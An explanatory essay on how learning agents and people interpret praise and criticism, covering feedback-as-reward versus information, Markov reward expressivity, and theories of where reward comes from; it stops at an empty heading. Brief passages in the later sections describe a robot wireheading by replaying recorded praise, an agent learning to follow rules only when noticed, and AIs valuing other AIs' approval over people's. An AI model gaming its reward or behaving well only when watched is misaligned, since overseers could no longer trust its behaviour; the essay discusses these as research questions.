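# How learning agents interpret human praise and criticism, and whether its meaning depends on their goals

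## What feedback, reward and goals are, and what is in dispute

Parents praise and scold, teachers grade, and for more than two decades engineers have trained machines with button presses and ratings from human trainers. These are all forms of evaluative feedback, which tells a learner how good or bad its behavior was. Gureckis, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a draft textbook chapter, contrasts it with corrective feedback, which gives the learner the right answer. A child who calls a bird a dog might hear "No, that's a bird." A student who sees only a grade knows roughly how good the exam was but not how to answer any question on it, and has to work that out. Researchers disagree about how people interpret evaluative feedback, how machines should interpret it, and whether its meaning depends on what the learner is trying to achieve.

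A small robot is at a junction three steps from its charging dock. It takes one step along the corridor toward the dock, and a person nearby says "good." The person later goes home, leaving the robot with only that word as feedback. There are four main ways to interpret it.

### Four readings of one word

The interpretation with the longest history in psychology treats feedback as reward. Praise is something the learner wants, like food or money, and it acts to get more. In a robot, each "good" adds a number, say +1, to a total that its designers built it to increase. The robot will step toward the dock again if that brings another "good." If the person praises approaches and ignores retreats, it will also back up so that it can step forward again. Once the person has left, the step brings no reward, and a robot that goes on learning will gradually stop preferring it, unless charging carries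 a reward of its own. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) compare this learner to a forager who abandons a path that no longer yields honey. They think people are different, and give the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing that way after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work. The example is invented and so isn't evidence, though most readers will know someone like Allen.

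The prediction about the empty corridor assumes that the robot is still learning and that silence counts as zero. If its engineers freeze its behavior on the day the person leaves, the robot keeps stepping forward whatever the word meant to it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that did count silence as zero, entering a 0 whenever the trainer gave no signal. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an agent that stops observing rewards when a human supervisor leaves, although the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. A robot built on that principle can go on maximizing praise after the person has left.

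Feedback as information about actions drops the idea that the word is worth having. "Good" now means that the step was right for that spot, or at least better than what the robot usually does there. Backing up to hear it again gains nothing. The robot steps forward, and it goes on doing so after the person leaves, since silence takes nothing back. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give this learner a precise form. It holds a set of candidate policies (a policy is a rule for picking an action in each situation), any of which might be the one the teacher has in mind, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

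$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy the teacher wants, $h_t$ is the history so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely candidates, "step forward along the corridor" and "step back," and expects people to praise a correct step nine times in ten and a wrong step one time in ten. If it steps forward and hears "good," the probability of the first candidate rises from 50 to 90 percent. A second "good" for another step forward raises it to nearly 99. But neither candidate covers what to do if someone leaves a box in the corridor.

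A robot that treats feedback as evidence of the teacher's goal considers why the person said it. Perhaps the person wants the robot charged, wants it out of the junction, or is pleased to see it moving at all. The robot weighs these explanations by how likely each would make the person to say "good". If charging seems most likely, the robot heads for the dock, goes around the box when there is one, and keeps serving the inferred goal after the person has gone home. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) is a recent example of this approach. It models the person as choosing among possible signals, with a probability that grows exponentially with how well each one scores under the person's hidden reward. The robot can still go wrong at the start by misjudging what the feedback is about. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026)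 points out that feedback may concern one action, a mistaken inference about the goal, a general preference, or how much help the person wants, and that an agent should not treat these as interchangeable.

A learner may also adopt the goal it has inferred. In another example from Ho and colleagues, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. She may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, or she may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. Either way, she shares even when he isn't there to praise her.

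The remaining reading is goal-dependent valuation, which holds that the value of an outcome, including praise, depends on what the learner is currently trying to achieve. When a person says "good" to a robot that steps toward a charging dock, a robot trying to charge gets useful confirmation of its route, while a robot trying to win approval has achieved its goal. For a robot carrying a parcel to the far end of the building, the praise has no value and may even be a sign that it has taken a wrong turn. This reading therefore makes no prediction until someone specifies the goal. The charging robot keeps walking toward the dock even after the person leaves, the approval-seeking robot behaves as it would under feedback as reward, and the courier turns around. Feedback as reward then looks like a special case in which the learner's goal is praise.

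Nearly all of these robots do the same thing on the next step, so the dispute has been hard to settle by casual observation. Ho and colleagues note that when a task consists of one choice, such as pressing a particular lever once, nobody can tell from the behavior whether feedback worked as an incentive or as a signal. The readings lead to different behavior over several steps, or when the corridor is changed or empty. It can also be hard to tell which reading an algorithm fits, and two surveys classify some algorithms differently. TAMER learns to predict a trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as replacing the task's reward with predicted human reward, while Zhang and colleagues list it under value. Advise counts a trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels for each action.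 Zhang and colleagues list it under reward, while the 2026 survey describes its inputs as labels on the policy.

### The Markov decision process

Telling reward from value takes some formal apparatus. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, describes a task like the robot's as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the learner can be in;
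- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the learner got there.

In the corridor example, the states are positions and the actions are steps. The reward is 10 for arriving at the dock and 0 for every other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Three routes lead from the junction to the dock. The corridor takes three steps, a side passage takes five, and a loop around the building takes eight. Possible policies include "always take the corridor" and "toss a coin between the corridor and the side passage".

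The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a route, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. For the corridor, it is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The same 10 arrives later on the longer routes, so the side passage returns 6.56 and the loop 4.78.

Value is the return an agent can expect from a situation or an action onward. At the junction, the coin-tossing robot gets 8.1 half the time and 6.56 the other half, so the junction has a value of 7.33 under its policy. Researchers write the value of a state $s$ under policy $\pi$ as $V^\pi(s)$ and the value of taking action $a$ there as $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Advantage is the difference between the two:

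$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

For the coin-tosser, entering the corridor has an advantage of $8.1 - 7.33 = +0.77$, and entering the side passage has an advantage of $-0.77$. If the robot improves until it always takes the corridor, the value of the junction rises to 8.1 and the advantage of entering the corridor falls to 0, even though that step is as good as before.

The step the person called "good" has a reward of 0, because the robot has not arrived anywhere, but it has a value of 8.1. So if the person is reporting on the task at all, they must be reporting its value or advantage, not its reward. Treating feedback as reward means adding the person's praise to the reward function, which changes the task.

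### Goals, and where the reward sits

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some real goals may not meet those conditions.

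*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) criticizes the use of "goal" in two senses in this literature. The word can mean maximizing return or a concrete accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. In the first sense, a reward-maximizing robot has one goal all its life, so there is little point in asking whether "good" changes its meaning with the robot's goals. Goal-dependent valuation needs the second sense, in which the robot can have different goals at different times, such as reaching the dock in the morning and the parcel room in the afternoon.

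By the textbook convention of Sutton and Andrew Barto, reward comes from outside the agent. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of its environment, including the machinery that computes its reward, even if that machinery is inside its body. The convention treats reward this way because reward defines the task, and an agent that could change its reward at will could make any behavior count as success. Under this convention, when "good" serves as reward, its value is already fixed when the robot receives it.

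Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, drops the assumption that reward depends only on the state of the environment. His agent selects a goal state $g$, and the reward is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the dock then gives a reward of 1 to a robot that has chosen the dock and 0 to one that has chosen the parcel room. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) takes the similar view that living things typically have no true reward function apart from their current goal.

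Defenders of the convention can reply that modelers could include the goal in the description of the environment, as they already do with hunger. "At the dock, needing charge" and "at the dock, carrying a parcel" become two states with two fixed rewards, and the reward function no longer depends on the goal. Gershman accepts that this works for any model of his kind. The mathematics alone therefore can't decide whether worth is fixed or depends on goals. He keeps the goal separate because an agent with a settled goal has far fewer states to search, and because this picture fits human psychology better, including the way people persist with goals they ought to drop. Whether reward originates in the world or in the agent is a further dispute, and redrawing the boundary between them in a model does not resolve it.

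### Three kinds of dependence

"The meaning of praise depends on the situation" can mean at least three things, which people often conflate. The meaning might depend on the learner's current policy, the teacher's goals, or the learner's own goals. The kind of evidence differs for each claim.

The policy is the easiest to test, because researchers only need to watch teachers. Suppose the robot has always gone the long way around the loop, and one day it turns into the side passage. Measured against its habits, the turn is worth $6.56 - 4.78 = +1.78$, and a person who grades on improvement says "good." If the robot has always taken the corridor, the same turn is worth $6.56 - 8.1 = -1.54$, and the same person objects. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found this reversal in people training a virtual dog. The same mediocre step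 drew mildly positive feedback on average when the dog had behaved badly before, and negative feedback when it had already done as well or better. They proposed modeling trainers' feedback as the advantage, which *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) writes as $f(s,a) = A^\pi(s,a)$. An ordinary reward function cannot reproduce the pattern, because it gives a step in a given state the same number whatever the learner's habits.

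Teachers with different goals can give the same praise, even when the robot and its habits stay the same. A technician who wants the battery full and a cleaner who wants the junction clear may both say "good" to the same step. Only the technician will object if the robot stops just short of the dock. Because studying the praised step more closely won't reveal which goal the person has, the robot needs feedback in other situations or some prior knowledge of what technicians and cleaners want.

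The advantage formula also has this dependence built in. $Q$ and $V$ both add up rewards, and when a trainer judges improvement, those rewards represent what the trainer wants. The formula does not include the learner's own objective. The dog experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but it does not show whether feedback also depends on the learner's goals.

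In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) had people learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract, fractal-like image that had appeared at the start of the trial with the label "Goal". People learned from these images, which had no value apart from the label, but they learned less well than from points, even when one image served as the goal for a whole block. Molinaro and Collins conclude that, besides primary rewards such as food and secondary rewards such as money, people have a third class of reward, made up of outcomes that get their value from the current goal.

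That directly supports the general claim that the value of an outcome depends on the learner's goals. Applying it to praise requires a further inference, because the experimenters chose the goals and a computer delivered the images. Unlike a fractal, praise also carries information about the person who gives it. A learner could give praise no weight in pursuing its own goals and still learn from it what the speaker wants. The courier robot, for example, could infer from "good" that the person would like it charged, and still carry on with the parcel.

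## What a reward function fixed in advance can express

In standard reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function before learning begins and the agent maximizes it, so the agent doesn't have to interpret praise. The reward function has to capture everything the designer wanted. Designers can't express every goal this way, although researchers disagree about how much that matters. If they could, interpreting feedback would only be a convenience for people who find reward functions hard to write.

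In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who will maximize any reward function she gives him. Alice first defines the task without mentioning reward, by sorting Bob's deterministic policies (those that fix one action for each situation) into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. The reward function must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current situation, the action taken and perhaps the situation that follows. Abel and colleagues proved that in some environments, Alice can sort the policies in ways that no Markov reward function can express. The same is true of some rankings of the policies from best to worst, and of some rankings of whole sequences of events.

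### A task that no Markov reward expresses

A delivery robot passes two junctions on every trip, whatever it does at them. At each one it can keep left or right. The designer wants it to keep to the same side at both, so that people know where to walk, but doesn't care which side. LR denotes the policy "left at the first junction, right at the second," and the other policies are named the same way. LL and RR are acceptable, and LR and RL are not.

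A Markov reward function for this task consists of four numbers: $a_L$ and $a_R$ for going left or right at the first junction, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ for the second. With discount factor $\gamma$, the returns are

$$G(LL) = a_L + \gamma b_L, \qquad G(RR) = a_R + \gamma b_R,$$

$$G(LR) = a_L + \gamma b_R, \qquad G(RL) = a_R + \gamma b_L.$$

The returns of LL and RR add up to $a_L + a_R + \gamma(b_L + b_R)$, and so do the returns of LR and RL. If LL and RR both had higher returns than LR and RL, the first total would be larger than the second, so no choice of the four numbers works. For example, suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every left turn and 0 for every right turn, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The returns are then 1.9 for LL, 1 for LR, 0.9 for RL and 0 for RR, so RR comes last even though it is one of the two acceptable policies.

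The example in the 2021 paper requires the opposite, a different action in each situation. This is the same problem with the labels swapped at one junction. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor, or how one situation leads to another, doesn't help. A larger version of the task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

To see whether such cases are rare, they drew random divisions of policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the divisions had no reward function. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random divisions are not a sample of what people want, so the experiment doesn't show how often such cases arise in practice. But a designer can check a particular case with the paper's efficient algorithm, which either finds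 a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal. A designer who settles for making LL optimal can reward left turns, and a robot that learns perfectly will do what people want. But they add that learners in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. A robot that has only half learned to keep left may end up with LR, which people in the corridor don't want but this reward function ranks above RR.

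### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces such failures to the preferences themselves. It considers someone's preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles over histories. A Markov reward function, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty.

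- Completeness: given any two prospects, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate, there are some odds at which a gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.
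- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility $u$ for every history, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. That already yields a reward of a kind, since each step can earn whatever it adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing it may require remembering the whole history. The fifth axiom removes that need. For a step $t$ and any two futures $A$ and $B$, it amounts to

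$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where $t \cdot A$ means "$t$, then $A$" and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. If $B$ is the empty history, with a utility of 0, this becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, which is the reward for the first step plus the discounted worth of everything after it. In plain words, the past can make the future matter less, but it can't change which future is better.

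The preferences of the delivery robot's designer violate this axiom. Let $A$ be "left at the second junction" and $B$ be "right at the second junction." After a left turn at the first junction, the designer prefers $A$, so the equation requires $u(A) > u(B)$, but after a right turn the designer prefers $B$, which requires $u(A) < u(B)$. Many ordinary wishes also depend on what happened earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't had it yet.

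In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues warn that using a Markov reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not that is appropriate. Completeness, for example, requires that happiness can be compared with justice, and a walk on the beach with breakfast, but some philosophers deny that such comparisons are always possible. Abel and colleagues recommend continuing to use rewards while being aware of what they rule out, and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

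Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, go further and argue that living things break two of the axioms. They say completeness fails because species in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. This is not very convincing, because the lack of a common ranking doesn't show that any one animal faces outcomes it can't compare. Their case against independence is stronger. Suppose an animal must gather food while keeping its risk of death to at most 5 percent. Foraging brings 10 units of food and a 10 percent risk of death, and hiding brings neither. The animal does best by tossing a fair coin between the two. But any reward function gives the coin toss the average of the values of foraging and hiding, so one of those must be at least as good as the toss, and the toss can't be the only best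 choice.

Preferences pooled from several people can be intransitive even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same question as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle of this kind to show that pooled preferences may fit no single reward, because the reward would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A.

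### What a score of 7 means

Even when a reward function exists, its individual numbers mean little. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use a distinction from linguistics to explain what a reward of "7" means. Syntax is the form of an expression and the rules for combining its parts, and semantics is what the expression means. On their account, rewards and the rule that adds them up over time are syntax, and the resulting preferences over policies are the semantics. Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way mean the same thing, just as two differently worded sentences can describe the same event.

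When the robot on its way to the charging dock gets a reward of 10 for arriving, the corridor has the highest return, followed by the side passage and then the loop. Raising the reward to 70 multiplies all three returns by seven and leaves the ranking unchanged, so 70 means the same as 10 did. If the designer instead keeps the 10 and adds 2 to the reward for every step, including the last, the corridor returns 13.5, the side passage 14.8 and the loop 16.2. The ranking reverses, even though every step gained the same amount, because longer trips collect the extra 2 more times. Some additions don't change which behavior is best, and Abel and Ho give the example of potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards.

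When a trainer scores a step 7, the robot learns very little unless it knows how the trainer scores other steps and how the scores combine. From someone who usually gives 9, a 7 is a criticism. Three 7s are better than a single 10 if the trainer wants scores added up along the route, but worse if the trainer cares only about the best moment. A robot that adds up the scores will get a ranking of policies, but it may not match the trainer's.

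This account specifies what the robot should look for but not how to find it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* does include a procedure for deriving rewards from preferences. The procedure sorts the options, which are each possible step and each step done twice in a row, from worst to best. For each option in between, it then searches for the odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good. Those odds give the utilities. Doing a step twice has utility $u(t \cdot t) = (1 + \gamma(t))\,u(t)$, so comparing it with doing the step once also gives the discount factor $\gamma(t)$.

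The procedure is fast, but it requires a person who can answer any question about such gambles and whose answers satisfy all five axioms. Someone who occasionally says "good" answers few of those questions, and the robot may not know which ones. The theorem also leaves open whose preferences count, since it applies equally to an agent's own wishes and to those of a designer who wants the agent to carry them out.

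### Adding memory

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that the delivery robot failed only because its description of the situation left out its turn at the first junction. If the robot remembers that turn, the second junction becomes two situations, "arrived after going left" and "arrived after going right." The designer can then give a reward of 1 for a matching turn. LL and RR each return 0.9, LR and RL return 0, and the reward is Markov again. Abel and colleagues excluded this repair by treating the list of situations as given.

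The same method works for many tasks that depend on the past. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes pairing the state of the environment with the state of a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. Two memory states would be enough for the coffee robot: "someone is waiting for coffee" and "nobody is waiting."

Memory also lets a reward function express a common form of risk aversion. Skalse and Abate note that a designer might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a curved function of the total reward, such as its square root, which gives 2.24 for the safe option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any such curve across all possible courses of events. But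 if the state records the total so far, the reward at each step can be the increase in the square root of that total. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* suggests a similar fix for a goal that penalizes variance. It also acknowledges that if rewards may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough and the reward hypothesis holds "trivially."

This generality has a price, which Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates with a procrastinator. Each day an agent chooses between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two kinds of value gives the following totals:

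| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Without a memory of having played, it faces the same choice the next day, plays again, and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis fixes this by carrying forward a weight for each objective. After one day of play, play has 0.5 of its original weight and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent goes to work.

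That remedy adds one number per objective to the state. Storing the full history adds far more. With four situations and three actions, the bound Pitis gives is $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, possible histories after ten steps, and a learner that treats each one as a new situation will hardly ever see the same one twice. The addition to the state can therefore be small when the designer knows what the robot has to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that earlier methods for extending the state relied on complete knowledge of how the reward worked. Its own algorithms are designed to learn from experience which past events matter.

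Memory doesn't help with every goal. Even if the foraging animal remembers every meal it has eaten, a coin toss can't be worth more than both of its outcomes. Another example from Skalse and Abate is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state." If the designer knows the building, a reward function can penalize the robot for entering any room with no way back. But those rooms differ between buildings, so no single reward function expresses the instruction in all of them. This is a problem for any reward function written before anyone knows where the robot will work.

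A designer can also use a reward with several components instead of a single number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such rewards can pick out every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Two components are enough for the delivery robot. Ignoring discounting, suppose the first component gives +1 for a left turn at the first junction and −1 for a left turn at the second, and the other component does the reverse. If the designer judges each policy by the lower of its two totals, LL and RR score 0 while LR and RL score −1. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, expressing these additional preferences requires breaking at least one of the axioms. The designer also has to adapt or give up algorithms that maximize a single sum.

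These limits also apply to systems that learn a reward function from people, because, as Skalse and Abate note, most of them fit a single Markov reward to their data. Suppose the robot varies its route, and a person at the second junction says "good" whenever it turns the same way as it did at the first. If the robot records only the junction and the direction, it will find that the person praises about half of its left turns and half of its right turns, and conclude that the direction doesn't matter. The robot gets the goal wrong even though it treats the praise as evidence of what the person wants, because the goals it can consider don't include the right one.

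## Three accounts of what a reward signal is

If reinforcement learning describes how children and other animals learn, something inside them has to supply the reward that a designer would specify for an artificial agent, and researchers disagree about what it is. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) traces the difficulty to two requirements. Reward has to be a signal simple enough for a brain to produce from birth, and it also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. Sweetness on the tongue is a simple enough signal, but few people have it as their ultimate aim. Some people ultimately aim to prove theorems or raise happy children, which no sense organ can detect.

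Praise is an awkward case because people have to understand it before it can please them, and many enjoy approval without thinking it is the point of what they do.

### Reward as an innate signal

One answer is that evolution wrote the reward function. Food, sex and injury trigger positive or negative reward signals from birth, and everything else acquires value by predicting them. De Font-Reaulx calls this view nativism. It suits temporal-difference learning, a standard algorithm that updates the value of a situation $s$ each time the learner receives a reward $r$ and moves on to the next situation $s'$:

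$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it found. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the value of the sound rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 after a second piece. If the cheese then stops coming, the value drops to 0.375 on the next trial and keeps falling. Dopamine neurons appear to signal errors of this kind, which is a large part of the view's appeal.

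Praise could be rewarding because it predicts something else, like a sound that signals cheese, or rewarding in itself, like the cheese. A child who hears "good" just before getting a biscuit will come to value the word, but that value should fade once the biscuits stop. If approval is rewarding in itself, it should keep its value without the biscuits.

Even food doesn't have an entirely fixed worth. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Some of the rats then ate their fill. These rats still pressed the lever as often as the hungry ones when it delivered nothing, but they stopped after a few trials when it delivered food. They had only ever eaten this food while hungry, so they had to taste it when full to learn that it was then worth little to them. Evolution may have fixed how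 rats respond to the taste, but they still had to learn what the food was worth in each condition.

### Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, proposes that humans have an innate drive called Approval Reward. It is strongest when someone is interacting with another person, Zoe, and each is paying attention to the other. The person finds it rewarding when Zoe seems to feel good and unpleasant when she seems to feel bad. The drive then spreads to similar situations, including those in which Zoe is absent and the person only imagines what she would think. Byrnes attributes these effects to a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but the existence of those cells is also a hypothesis.

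In most reinforcement learning, the reward function responds to events rather than imagined situations, and the agent generalizes afterward, through what it learns from the reward. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, argues that brains also generalize before the reward arrives. For example, genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one hidden somewhere in the room. If only the detector produced punishment, people would learn to stop it by closing their eyes. A brain that generalizes from the visible spider to the thought of a hidden one keeps producing the punishment. Praise can work the same way. Someone who puzzles over a remark for an hour and then realizes it was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, without hearing anything new. So even on an innate account, interpretation can come before reward.

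This weakens a test from the robot in the corridor, where a learner that treats praise as reward gradually stops taking the praised step once the person has gone home. A learner with Approval Reward can keep taking it by imagining the person's approval. Byrnes suggests that, in the case of compassion, the brain updates its model of other people's feelings only when they are physically present, so it doesn't unlearn the model in their absence. If the same holds for approval, the imagined reward could last, and Allen could keep writing short, clear sentences for an absent mentor even though praise is a reward to him. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that a learner took praise as information.

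On this proposal, evolution fixed a rule for converting other people's attitudes into reward, but it didn't fix how much praise is worth. Approval Reward, the innate drive, depends heavily on whom a person admires. If someone's friends and idols like baggy jeans, wearing baggy jeans brings a little pride, and in another crowd the same drive would attach that pride to skinny jeans. "Good" from an admired coach is worth more than "good" from a stranger. According to Byrnes, even the desires people endorse in themselves are mostly ones that would impress their friends and idols, so the drive does little to keep their goals stable.

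Byrnes doubts that engineers can simply copy the rule. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules," because the button rewards only the rule-following that the programmer sees. A robot with something like human pride would need a reward function that responds to its thoughts, and nobody knows how to write one that works like Approval Reward. Researchers haven't worked out the details in humans, an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body among people, and competition may discourage developers from trying. Language models show some of the relevant behavior because they learned to imitate people, but Byrnes takes no position on whether it would persist in more powerful models.

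In the comments on that essay, Byrnes reports "strong concerns" that the drive won't work in a highly capable AI, but admits having no proof that it can't. One worry is that an AI might feel for other AIs and be indifferent to people. It could also value praise from other AIs and not from people, since approval matters to an agent only when it comes from someone the agent looks up to. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* continues the project, on the premise that someone has already built a brain-like AI and asks Byrnes what reward function to give it.

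### Reductionism and wireheading

De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism makes science, love and greatness mere means to activating innate signals. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological hedonism, the doctrine that people ultimately seek only their own pleasure. Adding approval to the list of innate signals doesn't answer the objection, because a scientist would then pursue the truth for the sake of food and approval, and many scientists still wouldn't describe their work that way.

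The wireheading objection concerns agents that seek the signal instead of what it stands for. If reward is the signal itself, the best possible life is spent pressing a button that produces it. A robot that wants to hear "good" could record the word once and play it back forever. De Font-Reaulx points out that people treat as pathological comparable behavior in themselves, such as compulsive scrolling through bad news, and can resist it on reflection.

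Nativists reply that a signal can shape an agent without becoming what the agent seeks. *Reward Function Design* illustrates this with addictive drugs. Many people refuse a drug they know to be highly addictive. Their innate reward function would score the drug highly, but they choose by their learned values, which score it badly. Some go further and change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram or an opioid user takes naltrexone.

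That is a good answer to the claim that every reinforcement learner must end up pressing the button. But the protection may not last, because a few doses of the drug would feed large rewards into the learning rule and raise the learned value. The reply also gives up half of nativism. If people rightly resist the signal, the signal is not what they are trying to achieve, and nativists still have to say what is.

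### Goals that turn observations into reward

Juechems and Summerfield begin *Where does value come from?* (2019) with what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but animals in nature receive no numerical reward. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations, and the animal has to work out what they are worth. An agent that hears someone say "good" must also work out the word's value.

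Their solution extends an old theory of hunger and thirst. The body has setpoints, such as a desired level of hydration, and drinking is rewarding because it brings the body closer to one. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status. Let $\theta_t$ be the agent's current position on all these dimensions and $\theta^*$ the desired one. The distance between them, and the reward for reducing it, are

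$$\delta_t = \Big(\sum_i |\theta_{t,i} - \theta^*_i|^k\Big)^{1/k}, \qquad R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}.$$

The number $k$ controls how the dimensions combine, and $k = 2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose two violin pupils both want to reach 10 in popularity and 10 in skill. Nina has 9 in popularity and 4 in skill, and Omar has 4 and 9, so each is 6.08 from the goal. A compliment raises each pupil's popularity by one point. Nina's distance falls to 6.00, a reward of 0.08, and Omar's falls to 5.10, a reward of 0.98. Omar's reward is about twelve times Nina's for the same compliment. Another compliment would take Nina past her popularity setpoint, and her reward would be −0.08.

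Setpoints can't explain all reward-seeking, although some people do find extra praise embarrassing. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behavior, whatever the current setpoint. They note that people take another bite of dessert when full and linger at parties after their social duties are done. Hungry animals will also drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value.

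Gershman, whose agent receives a reward of 1 in its chosen goal state and 0 elsewhere, adds a rule for choosing the goal. An agent that picked goals by how much reward they bring would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman's agent instead picks goals by expected prediction error, which comes to

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat{V}_g(s),$$

where $V_g(s)$ is the return the agent would really get by pursuing goal $g$, and $\hat{V}_g(s)$ is its present estimate. If learning to juggle would return 5 and the agent expects 2, juggling has an appeal of 3. Once the agent can juggle and knows what to expect, the appeal is 0 and it moves on. A teacher's approval, taken as a goal, should likewise lose its pull when the pupil can get it reliably.

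An agent that sets its own rewards could apparently wirehead by declaring every situation highly rewarding and doing nothing more. Under Gershman's rule, the gain would not last, because no situation is better than expected once every situation is rewarding. He adds that animals that enjoyed being eaten would not have survived to pass on that preference.

### What sets the goals

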